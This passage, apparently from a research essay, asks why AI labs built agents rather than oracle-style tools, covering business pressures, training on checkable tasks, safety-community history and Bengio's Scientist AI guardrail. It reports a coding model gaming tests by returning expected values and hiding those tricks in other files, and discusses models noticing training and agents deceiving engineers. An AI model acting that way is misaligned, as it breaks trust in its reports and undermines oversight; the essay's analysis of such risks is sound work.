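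By 2026 they had also made commitments that would be hard to meet without rapid growth. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, more than its current revenue. Its share sale in November raised a record $81.34 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). A company with these commitments could hardly withdraw its best-selling agent to try out a safer design. But the commitments resulted from the company's bet on AI, so they can't explain why it made that bet.

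Xinhua also reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Most of this loss came from non-cash accounting charges, not from selling agents below cost. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, notes that these charges made up $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion loss in the first half of the year.

Customers are less sure that the spending is worthwhile. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Bain in which 40% of nearly 1,000 companies reported cost savings of less than 10% from AI. Demand might fall if savings stay that low, but that would not necessarily help tool AI, since disappointed companies could buy less AI of any kind.

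### How long the agents can work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined the "50% time horizon" as the time human experts need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The best models then had a horizon of about an hour. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models were still improving fast at work relevant to AI research and their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

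The exact numbers are uncertain because METR had few very long tasks in early 2026, and Cotra gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the whole approach overstates what the models can do. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's work, he finds that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long as the tasks AI completes there 80% of the time. This difference matters a good deal for forecasts of superintelligence but less for the choice between agents and tools, because an agent that reliably does twenty minutes of a programmer's work may already be worth buying.

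### Why checkable tasks favor agents

Programming became the first big market for agents partly because a computer can check the work. DoNews points out that programmers already had well-defined tasks and test results, so they could easily see whether an agent had finished the job. Automatic checking also makes the agents cheap to train.

Suppose a company wants its model to fix bugs. It collects faulty programs, each with a set of tests that will fail until someone fixes the fault. Reinforcement learning can then proceed as follows:

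1. The model tries to fix one program eight separate times. In each attempt it chooses its own steps, such as opening a file, changing a line or running the program.
2. A computer runs the tests. The attempt earns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.
3. The training software subtracts the average reward of the eight attempts from each one. If two passed, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25.
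4. The software adjusts the network to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.
5. The model moves on to the next program.

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. The company therefore needs tasks that the model can do some of the time, and harder ones as the model improves.

In a hypothetical case, a company has to judge eight attempts at each of 500,000 programs, or 4 million attempts in total. At 15 minutes each, checking them by hand would take a million hours, or about 500 working years, and cost $50 million at $50 an hour. Having a computer test them at one cent per attempt would cost $40,000. The company would have to pay for the computing that produces the attempts either way.

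This training can help agents complete longer tasks, because small errors add up. If a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 0.99^100 of such tasks, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90%. Real agents can also notice and correct their mistakes. Training on whole tasks rewards that too, since wrong turns before the right answer don't lower the score.

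AI has improved most on tasks where answers can be checked automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where software can verify the answers. It finds no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools, although there was too little earlier data to be sure. METR also tested models on some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

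Automatic checking does not always require an agent. In mathematics, a model only has to write a proof, which a computer can then check. Checking favors agents when the system has to act to find out what is wrong, as it does with a faulty program. Even then, a company can train an agent in a sealed test environment and sell it as a tool that proposes changes for a programmer to approve. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before many of its actions. But as the agent gets faster, approvals take up a larger share of the total time (Amdahl's law), so the user has more reason to switch them off.

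Designers of non-agentic systems have a harder problem than designers of agents, because the behavior they care about most has no easy test. In the Alignment Research Center's diamond example, no test suite could reward an AI for reporting the theft. Oracles would have this technical disadvantage even if customers had no preference between them and agents.

Automatic tests can also reward the wrong thing. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Anthropic's report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. Users complained that the model hid these tricks in other files. Companies kept selling coding agents, so the flaw evidently did not drive customers away.

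### The reasons companies give

Companies mostly explain their agents by what customers can do with them. Altman predicted in January 2025 that agents would "materially change the output of companies". That May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described an agent that could use the web to "get stuff done for you". The agent could also watch a user perform a task once and learn to plan similar ones. These are sales pitches, but they are at least consistent with Gwern's claim that customers want results more than advice.

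Competition is another motive. *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI is promoting Codex to win business customers from Anthropic, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026. A company that offered only advice would have to persuade those customers to do more of the work themselves.

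A third motive is that companies want agents to do their own AI research. In July 2025 an OpenAI researcher boasted that he and his colleagues were working hard to automate their own job, after their latest agent had helped to train a better version of itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's filing for investors to mean that its core plan is for AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Misleading investors in such a filing can lead to lawsuits, so it is somewhat stronger evidence than a slogan. A tool could suggest experiments, but a company that wants thousands of them overnight will prefer a system that runs them.

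Anthropic is a useful test of how strong these pressures are, because profit is not its only legal purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and the responsible development of AI. Several of its founders had worked on AI safety, and Dario Amodei had co-written the debate proposal in 2018. Anthropic should have been the large developer most likely to hold out for non-agentic systems, but it became the leading seller of coding agents.

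The founders may have felt that competition left them no choice, or they may never have thought a non-agentic design was worth its disadvantages. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. That argument resembles the forecast that agents will outcompete non-agentic designs, so ideas from the safety community may have influenced the company's decisions.

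Yudkowsky and Soares agree that agents make business sense, and add that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Longer tasks require more initiative, so a company that only wanted its model to handle longer tasks might get a more agent-like system. Neither the business explanation nor the technical one involves the essays. Yudkowsky wrote one of the best known of them and might be reluctant to blame it, but he would also have had no influence over most of the people who bought Claude Code.

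### Whether commerce explains what researchers studied

Charities do not need to sell anything, so demand for coding agents cannot directly explain which research they fund. That demand may still influence their funding by affecting which systems researchers can study. A doctoral student with two years to finish a project can rent a coding agent today and test it on tasks that a computer scores. There is no superhuman oracle to test, and a theoretical paper about one may be harder to finish and publish.

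METR's work shows this influence in a nonprofit. Its best-known measure concerns the length of tasks an AI carries out, so it applies only to systems that act. Eleven people contributed to the November 2026 report, while Arb Research estimated that at most ten full-time staff were working on Scientist AI a year earlier. METR studies agents because companies are releasing them, and a group that wants to warn people about dangerous systems has good reason to test the ones that exist.

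This explanation works well from 2024 onward but poorly before then. When Shah entered the field and began working on inferring people's values, no company was selling a general-purpose agent. Safety researchers who ignored tools in those years must have been relying on a forecast of the market, or on the assumption that advanced AI would have goals.

Before companies sold agents, commercial pressure could discourage research on tools only if people believed that agents would outcompete tools, and the essays were one source of that belief. Once agents were on sale, researchers no longer needed the essays to believe this.

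### Safety networks and the founding of the laboratories

People worried about AI risk also helped create the companies that later built agents. Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* (2021) that Hassabis and Legg attended the Singularity Summit in 2010 hoping to meet the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky's institute organized the conference, and Thiel was one of its main donors. Thiel's fund and Tallinn both became early investors in DeepMind. Tallinn was discussing oracles with Karnofsky at about the same time.

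Altman tweeted in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in general AI, helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took the idea seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was partly teasing a prominent critic, and he gave no details. But he took part in the decision to start OpenAI, so his account of it is better evidence than an outsider's guess.

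Documents from 2015 support a connection between OpenAI and writing on AI risk. That February, Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In May he told Elon Musk, in an email later made public through a lawsuit, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. DeepMind, which the safety network had helped to fund, belonged to Google by then and so had become a reason to start OpenAI.

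In 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which listed a household robot among its goals. Karnofsky, who had proposed tool AI, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it mainly hoped to influence how OpenAI approached safety and governance. In 2021 Tallinn led the first investment round in Anthropic.

These connections mean that the commercial pressure came partly from within the safety community. Without Thiel's and Tallinn's money, DeepMind might have started more slowly, and without DeepMind, Altman and Musk would have had less reason to found OpenAI. The race to build agents might then have begun some years later. It is much more doubtful that companies would have raced to build something else, since Legg had defined intelligence in terms of agents before he met Thiel.

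None of this shows that the arguments against tool AI influenced the laboratories. DeepMind had its founders and its approach before the 2012 dispute. OpenAI's founders could have read Bostrom's objections to tools in the book Altman recommended, but Altman's email is about who would build AI first, not whether it should act. The safety network seems to have given money, introductions and a sense of urgency to people who had already decided to build agents, or who hired researchers who had.

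## Cases where one of the suspected causes was absent

The agent tradition, the hope of profit and the safety community's ideas mostly pushed the laboratories in the same direction, so it is hard to separate their effects. Cases where one of the three was weak or absent are more informative, although they always differed in some other way too.

### Language models from 2020 to 2023

For about three years, the leading commercial AI was close to an oracle. In June 2020 OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to outside programmers, who sent it some text and got back a continuation. ChatGPT, which followed in November 2022, answered a question and then did nothing until the user sent another. The essays against tool AI were already years old, and they had not stopped the industry from building these systems.

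OpenAI didn't choose this form for safety. Predicting text happened to produce the most general abilities of any training method, and a good text predictor can answer questions. This fits the explanation based on the habits of machine learning, since the method that worked best was not reinforcement learning.

People tried to turn the models into agents almost at once. Within weeks of GPT-3's release, someone connected it to a computer's command line to see whether it could run by itself. Google researchers used a language model to choose actions for a robot, and the startup Adept formed solely to build agents on such models. In spring 2023 a free program called AutoGPT became famous. It gives a language model a goal and asks for the next step, carries out that step (a web search, for example), adds the result to the text and asks again. Tallinn had described nearly the same loop in 2011,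 as the "master" program that would turn an oracle into an agent.

AutoGPT mostly failed, because the models of the time made too many mistakes to finish long tasks. Oracle-like products therefore lasted as long as they did because agents didn't work yet, and any efforts to protect them contributed little.

In those years, excellent text predictors were available and there were almost no agents to study, so commercial incentives can't easily explain why so few safety researchers worked on how to keep a predictor from becoming an agent. The 2023 proposal by Hubinger and his colleagues was the main exception. Perhaps researchers still pictured advanced AI as an agent, or perhaps they expected agents to arrive soon. Gwern's essay encouraged that expectation, so if it ever deterred many people from this work, it probably did so then. There may also have been too little time, since the period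 lasted only three years and many researchers may not have taken language models seriously until near the end.

### Scoring the predictions

In 2023, people on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum began to compare the old predictions with what had happened. One writer credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI in 2012, but thought Gwern's forecast was proving more accurate because developers were turning the models into agents as fast as they could. Another was tempted to say that neither side had been more accurate. AI had become far more general than supporters of tool AI had expected, but it was also "extremely non-agentic", which surprised the writer, who had thought such general ability would require agency.

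A third person complained that alignment theorists had never predicted this gap between intelligence and agency, and wouldn't trust their warnings until they revised their models. Someone replied that there was no gap, because language models learn from text written by agents, produce plans without being asked, and can control a robot with no further training.

Participants also discussed the argument about hidden danger. In an old illustration, a magic broom told to fill a cauldron floods the room, because extra water makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. One participant pointed out that a robot running on a language model would probably fill the cauldron and stop. Understanding what people mean by an instruction had turned out to be easier than critics of tool AI expected, at least for models no more capable than GPT-4.

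One person said they would count themselves as very wrong if the best systems in 2028 were still basically autocomplete and unable to take long series of actions without people. Coding agents could already take such actions in 2026, so the prediction held.

| Prediction | How it looked in 2023 | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: a very capable AI can be a tool | Right | Right, since the same models can still just answer questions |
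| Karnofsky: tools will be the normal form of advanced AI | Right | Wrong about what the leading companies are trying to build |
| Gwern: agents will outcompete tools | Undecided | Right in programming, and less clear in other work |
| Gwern: systems that act will be more intelligent | Doubtful, because the models learned from fixed text | Partly right, because training on whole tasks has added a lot |

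Gwern gave no date for the forecast, so it could not be wrong about timing. But timing matters a lot to someone deciding what to study. Eight years passed between the essay and the first agents from the big companies, and for about half of that time the most advanced AI systems in public use were close to oracles. A researcher who gave up on oracles in 2016 because they expected agents to win was right about the outcome but missed several years when the work would have applied to the leading products.

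### Military drones

Armies have strong reasons to take people out of decisions, and the officials who write their rules were probably not influenced by arguments on LessWrong. In late 2021 Gwern cited drones as confirmation of the 2016 essay. Gwern wrote that promises to have a person authorize every attack had collapsed in less than a decade, and that autonomous drones were perhaps already killing people in Libya. According to Gwern, the US Department of Defense now merely wanted its AI to follow principles such as being "equitable" or "traceable".

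Both examples are weaker than they sound. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen a person and killed them. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons dates from November 2012, six months after Karnofsky's post, and it never required a person to approve each attack. It requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before anyone develops or fields them, and it calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording gave the department discretion from the start, and the department kept the phrase when it revised the directive in January 2023, so it did not go back on a written rule.

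The pressure Gwern described is still real. A drone that waits for approval by radio is useless once the enemy jams the radio. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used drones whose software takes over for the last stretch of the flight. An operator still picks the target first, but if the jamming starts earlier, the software has to take over earlier.

Competition can therefore reduce human control in a field where the essays had no influence, which makes it less likely that industry needed the essays to build agents. But war is the case most favorable to this conclusion, because combatants face armed attack, while an insurance company that takes nine minutes to check a claim faces only business rivals. The drones are also evidence about what organizations use, and only very weak evidence about why a safety researcher in Oxford or Berkeley would choose one topic over another.

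### Developers who had little to do with the essays

If the essays had been the main obstacle, developers who never read them should have built more non-agentic systems, but Chinese companies did not. In October 2024, the same month that Anthropic let Claude operate a computer, the Beijing company Zhipu introduced AutoGLM, which operates smartphone apps for its user. In July 2025 Moonshot presented its Kimi K2 model as "open agentic intelligence", and a month later DeepSeek described a new model as its first step toward the agent era. The similar timing suggests that the technology and the customers mattered more than anything on LessWrong. But Chinese companies follow American ones closely, so they may have copied the choice.

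University researchers had no customers, and some of them built agents too. In October 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between writing out its reasoning and taking actions, such as looking something up. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal whose work helped to found deep learning, writes in *Introducing LawZero* that AI research, and especially his own, had long taken human intelligence as its model, "including its capacity for agency". This is good evidence that the agent framing existed outside the safety community, because neither the pursuit of sales nor the essays seems to have prompted it.

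These are poor comparison groups. Keeping a very capable AI in the role of a tool is a safety measure, and most developers outside the safety community weren't worried about superintelligence, so they had no reason to work on that measure whether or not they had read Gwern. A better comparison group would be people who feared an AI catastrophe but hadn't encountered the arguments against tools. There are hardly any, since most people with that fear got it from the writers who made those arguments.

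### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio comes closer than most to being a case where a suspected cause was absent. In his April talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) said he had read several books about AI safety and talked to people about it, but had not taken the arguments seriously. After ChatGPT appeared, he began to think about the future of his children and grandchild, and he changed the direction of his research in 2023. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit developing Scientist AI.

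Bengio does not say that the arguments against tool AI had ever held him back. Before he changed his mind, he had not been worried. He did know some of the earlier thinking about oracles, and in the same talk he contrasted his design with a decade of work on oracles that might have an agent hidden inside. He seems to have treated the hidden-danger argument as a design requirement, since he wanted an oracle with no agent in it. The essays and papers that made this argument may therefore have helped to produce some non-agentic research. Bengio was also unusually free to act on his change of mind, because a famous professor can take up an unfashionable topic with much less risk than a doctoral student can.

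### How Scientist AI is supposed to work

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in the most detail. The design's core is a "Predictor", a neural network that estimates how likely a statement is to be true.

The training data need some preparation first. Suppose a job candidate says "I agree with you" in an interview. An ordinary language model learns to produce such sentences, including the flattery. The Predictor instead receives the fact that the candidate said this, and has to estimate whether the candidate agreed or, for instance, just wanted the job. In his talk, Bengio compared ordinary models to actors, who learn to imitate or please people, and his own to a psychologist, who tries to understand people and can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

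The developers then train the Predictor on a fixed collection of such records. They never use what happened after people read its predictions to reward it or to choose between versions. Later events can go into a future model's training data, but only as further facts to explain. Armstrong and O'Rorke wanted much the same thing from their counterfactual oracle.

Their oracle had the drawback that it described a world in which nobody had read the forecast. Bengio and his colleagues look instead for a forecast that stays correct after people read it. Suppose a street will be jammed with probability 0.8 − q if the published forecast is q, because a more alarming forecast keeps more drivers away. The forecast is correct if

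q = 0.8 − q

which gives q = 0.4. If the system announces a 40% chance of a jam, just enough drivers stay away to make it 40%. Sometimes several forecasts would each come true, as when a rumor about a bank can either start a run or calm one. Ordinary software outside the Predictor then has to choose between them by rules that people can inspect.

The same software can use the Predictor as a guardrail on an agent. Before the agent acts, the Predictor estimates the probability p of some harm that the designers have described in words, once for the case where the action goes ahead and once for the case where it doesn't. The software calculates

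increase in risk = log(p / (1 − p)) with the action − log(p / (1 − p)) without it

and blocks the action if the result reaches a threshold. Say an agent wants to install an update on a hospital's servers. If the Predictor gives a 1% chance of a dangerous failure without the update and 2% with it, the increase is about 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 would stop the update, and a threshold of 1 would let it through.

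### The safety proof and its assumptions

A Predictor could still turn out dangerous by accident, for instance by regularly underestimating the harm in the steps of some plan. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance of this:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

All possible Predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a million, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

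The proof is only a few lines long, and the only difficulty is showing that R and C are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In one illustration, a mental-health chatbot can do severe harm only if the guardrail wrongly passes 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. But errors are often related, and the true share could be far larger. For example, a Predictor that failed to detect one style of manipulation might pass thousands of harmful messages for that reason alone. Bengio and his colleagues say that the theorem does not assume independence and that the 1% is only an illustration.

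The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world, so nothing should push training toward dangerous Predictors. In practice, nobody can calculate R or C directly. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar training scores, but failing to find any would not show that R is small. The proof also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or harms that can't be inferred from the data.

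### What LawZero had by late 2026

The paper presents no test of a working Scientist AI. It states what the data preparation must achieve but gives no complete method, and it leaves experiments for later. One set of experiments on LawZero's *Research* page concerns ordinary language models. The researchers disturbed the internal signals of several open models while they processed one sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Since developers use one of these disturbances during training, a model might be able to notice that it is in training. The experiments provide a useful warning about existing AI, but they don't test Bengio's alternative. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

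Bengio told Goldman (2026) that his recent research had improved his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin".

Funding has come much faster than results. LawZero started with about US$30 million, which Bengio expected to last some 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By late August 2025 it had raised over $35 million, including a grant from the Gates Foundation (LawZero, 2025). In September 2026 Canada and Germany together promised up to C$300 million, some of which will pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership with two Canadian data-center companies (LawZero, 2026). That is a large sum for research on non-agentic AI, but very small compared with AI companies' budgets. Anthropic's purchase commitments through 2030 average nearly US$300 million a day.

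Staff numbers have probably grown more slowly. LawZero (2025) reported a technical team of over 15 researchers at its launch, so Arb Research's estimate of 1 to 10 full-time staff on Scientist AI looks low, unless several of them worked on other things. In July 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) still described LawZero as a humble nonprofit with the atmosphere of a startup.

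Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026 for the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, summarizes two criticisms of Scientist AI. The first is that the approach may not be technically sound in practice. The second is that it may come too late to matter, because the leading models are improving so quickly and are so expensive to match.

### Turning the Predictor into an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio's team, describes a way somebody could turn the team's system into an agent, and the method is essentially Tallinn's loop. The paper proposes guardrails, security around the system and laws as defenses, so the design alone does not answer the instability argument.

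One commenter on the online summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argued that the line between an agent and a predictor is less sharp than it looks. A program that rates chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a chess player, without any internal change, if someone always plays the move it rates highest.

Another commenter answered that whether a system becomes a powerful agent depends on how it is trained. A system rewarded for raising a company's share price over years of decisions will almost certainly become one if it becomes competent at all. This is much less likely for a system graded only on its answers and not on what happens afterward. People could still build an agent around those answers, but they wouldn't have to.

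The first commenter doubted that this decision would be easy to stick to. People may build an agent by accident whenever an oracle's answers regularly lead to actions. A third commenter gave the example of someone who asks an oracle for code to run a robot and installs whatever comes back. The defender conceded that such a loop could be dangerous, but denied that every oracle becomes an agent as soon as people act on its answers. An honest oracle gives every engineer the same answer about whether a bridge is safe, whereas an agent that wanted the bridge closed would tell a trusting engineer that it was unsafe and might tell a contrary one that it was fine.

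A commenter also suggested that if a predictor needs far more computing than an agent to reach the same ability, such as finding a cure for cancer, the extra computing might bring back some of the agency that the training method avoided. The commenter thought this might depend on the ability, and was unsure whether anyone could work it out without experiments.

The critics seem right that converting a tool into an agent is easy. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the Predictor inside an agent. But LawZero's first planned product is a guardrail for other people's agents, so it doesn't depend on tools outcompeting agents. The more agents companies sell, the more useful a guardrail becomes. A machine can also check an action far faster than a person can, so an owner gains less speed by removing the guardrail than by removing a human reviewer. An owner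 in a hurry may still switch it off, or raise the threshold until it rarely blocks anything.

### Belief, money and the British programme

LawZero grew quickly, but its early donors make it doubtful that disbelief in non-agentic AI had held up the work until an important person stopped disbelieving. According to LawZero, they included the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom had been close to the debate about AI risk for years. Tallinn had called oracles unstable in 2011. He may have changed his mind since, or he may have decided that a guardrail was worth having in a world of agents. Either way, he funded the work when Bengio, a well-known scientist, proposed it. If Bengio had asked for the money in 2016, he might well have got some of it.

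This suggests a shortage of people able and willing to lead such a project, but it doesn't explain the shortage. Gwern's essay could have discouraged someone less famous from applying, and the donors would not have known.

The public funding is even harder to interpret as a judgment on tool AI. In February 2026, a joint declaration by Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The alliance was meant to reduce the two countries' dependence on foreign technology. When the funding came, Canada's AI minister praised it for strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity", according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Both governments might have funded a very different project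 if an equally prominent scientist had offered to run it in Montreal.

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme is a useful comparison because the belief preceded the funding. David Dalrymple, who designed the programme, had already worked on AI safety at Oxford. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government body that funds risky research, gave it £59 million. The programme aims to build a "gatekeeper" that allows an AI's plan only with a mathematical proof that the plan meets a safety requirement. For a power grid, engineers would need a formal model of the grid and an exact statement of which voltages and frequencies are acceptable. The proof would then put an upper limit on the probability of leaving that range. Users of Scientist AI can instead describe the harm in ordinary language, but they get an estimate rather than a proof.

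Dalrymple's case suggests that money and an institution willing to take risks can start such work even when belief has not changed. The case isn't independent of Bengio's, since Bengio became the programme's scientific director in 2024 and the 2026 paper on the Predictor thanks the agency among its supporters. Both projects also took off after ChatGPT had made governments nervous about AI in general.

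That paper's authorship fits the same reading. Ten of its 16 authors belong to LawZero and four to Arb Research, which reviews the safety field every year. People who knew the field well, and presumably its arguments about oracles, joined the work once a funded project existed.

However, more belief or more money would have achieved less in 2012. The Predictor has to handle statements in ordinary language about almost anything, and no neural network could do that then. If LawZero had existed at the time, it could have funded more theory like Armstrong's, and perhaps small experiments, but it could not have started building the system Bengio is building now.

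## Whether a small community's expectations could steer the field

If researchers avoid tool AI because they expect agents to win, nobody makes the tools good enough to compete, and agents win. The researchers' expectation would then have helped cause the outcome. Sociologists and economists have described several ways this can happen. The conditions these require might hold among a few hundred safety researchers but not in the AI industry.

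### How an expectation can come true

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, tells a parable about a solvent bank in 1932. A rumor spreads that the bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and it fails. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. Astronomers' predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit.

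A self-fulfilling prophecy has to start as a false belief. If the bank in Merton's example had already been insolvent, the rumor would only have brought its collapse forward. Merton adds that the prophet will later cite what happened as proof of having been right all along, so the bank's closing alone doesn't establish whether the rumor was true when it started.

Merton doubted that information campaigns could do much against such beliefs, and put more trust in institutions. An average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the years around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after the government began to insure deposits and passed other banking laws, the average fell to 28. An insured depositor has no reason to join a run, even if everyone else does.

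A technology can win in a similar way, though more slowly. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where many cars arrive at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. A chance event, such as a dog running into the road on the first day, might put one side far enough ahead that everybody has a good reason to choose it.

In Arthur's model, two kinds of buyers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. For the buyers who naturally prefer A, the payoffs are

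A: a + r × (number who have already chosen A)

B: b + r × (number who have already chosen B)

Here a is larger than b, and r is the improvement that each earlier buyer brings. Suppose a is 10 points higher than b, and r is 1. If B leads by more than 10 buyers, even the people who prefer A will choose B, and its lead can only grow. This lock-in requires r to be positive. If popularity made a technology more expensive, as it does for hydroelectric power once the best dam sites are gone, a large lead would tend to shrink.

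Expectations play no part in this early version, because the buyers consider only past choices. The published article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that rational expectations about later buyers can make lock-in worse. A buyer who expects B to win has a reason to choose it before it is far ahead. Agents may have had a similar lead among safety researchers, who had more theory to build on if they studied agents.

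Some economists doubt that markets often get stuck with the wrong technology. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether people lock themselves into mistakes they could fix when they can easily find out that they chose wrong. If a better product exists, somebody should be able to make money by selling it. That objection is weaker for tool AI than for most products, because much of a tool's advantage would be a lower risk of catastrophe, and most of the people who benefit from that are not the customers.

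### When expectations outweigh history

Arthur's model doesn't specify when people's beliefs about the future can overcome a head start. Krugman's *History vs. Expectations* (a 1989 working paper, published in a journal in 1991) gives an exact condition. In his model, a country has two industries, say farming and electronics. Farming pays a fixed wage, while the wage in electronics rises with the number of people working in it. Each worker prefers the industry everyone else is in, so the whole country could end up in either one.

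If workers looked only at today's wages, the outcome would depend on where most of them started. But changing jobs is costly, so they also consider future wages, which depend on where other workers will go. Let q be the value of having a job in electronics instead of farming. Then

speed of movement into electronics = γ × q

r × q = today's wage gap + the rate at which q is rising

The number γ measures how easily people change jobs, and r is the interest rate, or how heavily they discount the future. The last term lets expectations in, because a worker may accept a lower wage in electronics today if q is about to rise. If β is the amount by which each additional worker raises the electronics wage, expectations can decide the outcome only when

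r² < 4βγ

Even then, expectations determine the outcome only if the country starts in a middle range, which Krugman calls the overlap. Outside that range, history determines it. In his numerical example, β is 1 and r is 0.1, so γ, the ease of changing jobs, has to be above 0.0025 for expectations to matter. If r were 0.5, γ would have to be 25 times as high.

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI safety, but the formula suggests that two features of the field have opposite effects. Safety researchers change topics quickly, which gives expectations more influence. Many of them also think very capable AI is only a few years away, which gives expectations less influence, because someone who believes that has little use for a field that might flourish in fifteen years and will probably work on whatever is already productive.

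The direction of invention also depends on the expected market. In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2002) studies inventions that help different factors of production, such as skilled and unskilled labor. Inventors have an incentive to serve the more abundant factor because it offers more customers (the market size effect), but also to serve the scarcer one because its products are more expensive (the price effect). The strength of each effect depends on how easily one factor can replace the other.

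By analogy, a tool and an agent that do the same job are substitutes, so inventors will tend to work on whichever has the larger market, which for coding is now agents. A guardrail that checks what agents do is a complement to agents. As companies deploy more agents, good checking becomes scarce and people will pay more for it, which should attract inventors. This reasoning supports LawZero's plan to start with a guardrail. Inventors pay for either kind of research long before they sell anything, so their beliefs about the market matter most when there are no sales figures, as with general-purpose agents in 2016.

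### A tipping point for a small field

A simple model with invented numbers shows how pessimism could keep a field from forming. Suppose a researcher who works on non-agentic designs gains

p × b × n

where p is the believed chance that anyone will use such designs, b is the benefit from each colleague, and n is the number of people already in the field. Colleagues help by checking proofs, sharing code and reviewing papers. Any other safety topic pays the researcher a fixed amount a. Joining is worthwhile once n passes the tipping point

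n* = a / (p × b)

Suppose a is 20 and b is 1. The tipping point is then 40 people if researchers believe that p is 0.5, and 200 if they believe that p is 0.1.

Suppose 60 people already work on these designs. If p is 0.5, each gains 30, which is more than 20, so others join. If p is 0.1, each gains only 6, so people leave until the field is empty, even though the designs are just as good.

The pessimism can prove correct as well only if the real chance of use depends on how much research people do. Suppose that chance is 0.1 when nobody works on the designs and rises by 0.1 for every 50 researchers, up to 0.5. If everyone believes it is 0.1, everyone leaves the field and the belief is correct. If everyone believes it is 0.5, the field can grow to 200 people, which raises the chance to 0.5. Either belief would be correct once people had acted on it, much as in Krugman's overlap.

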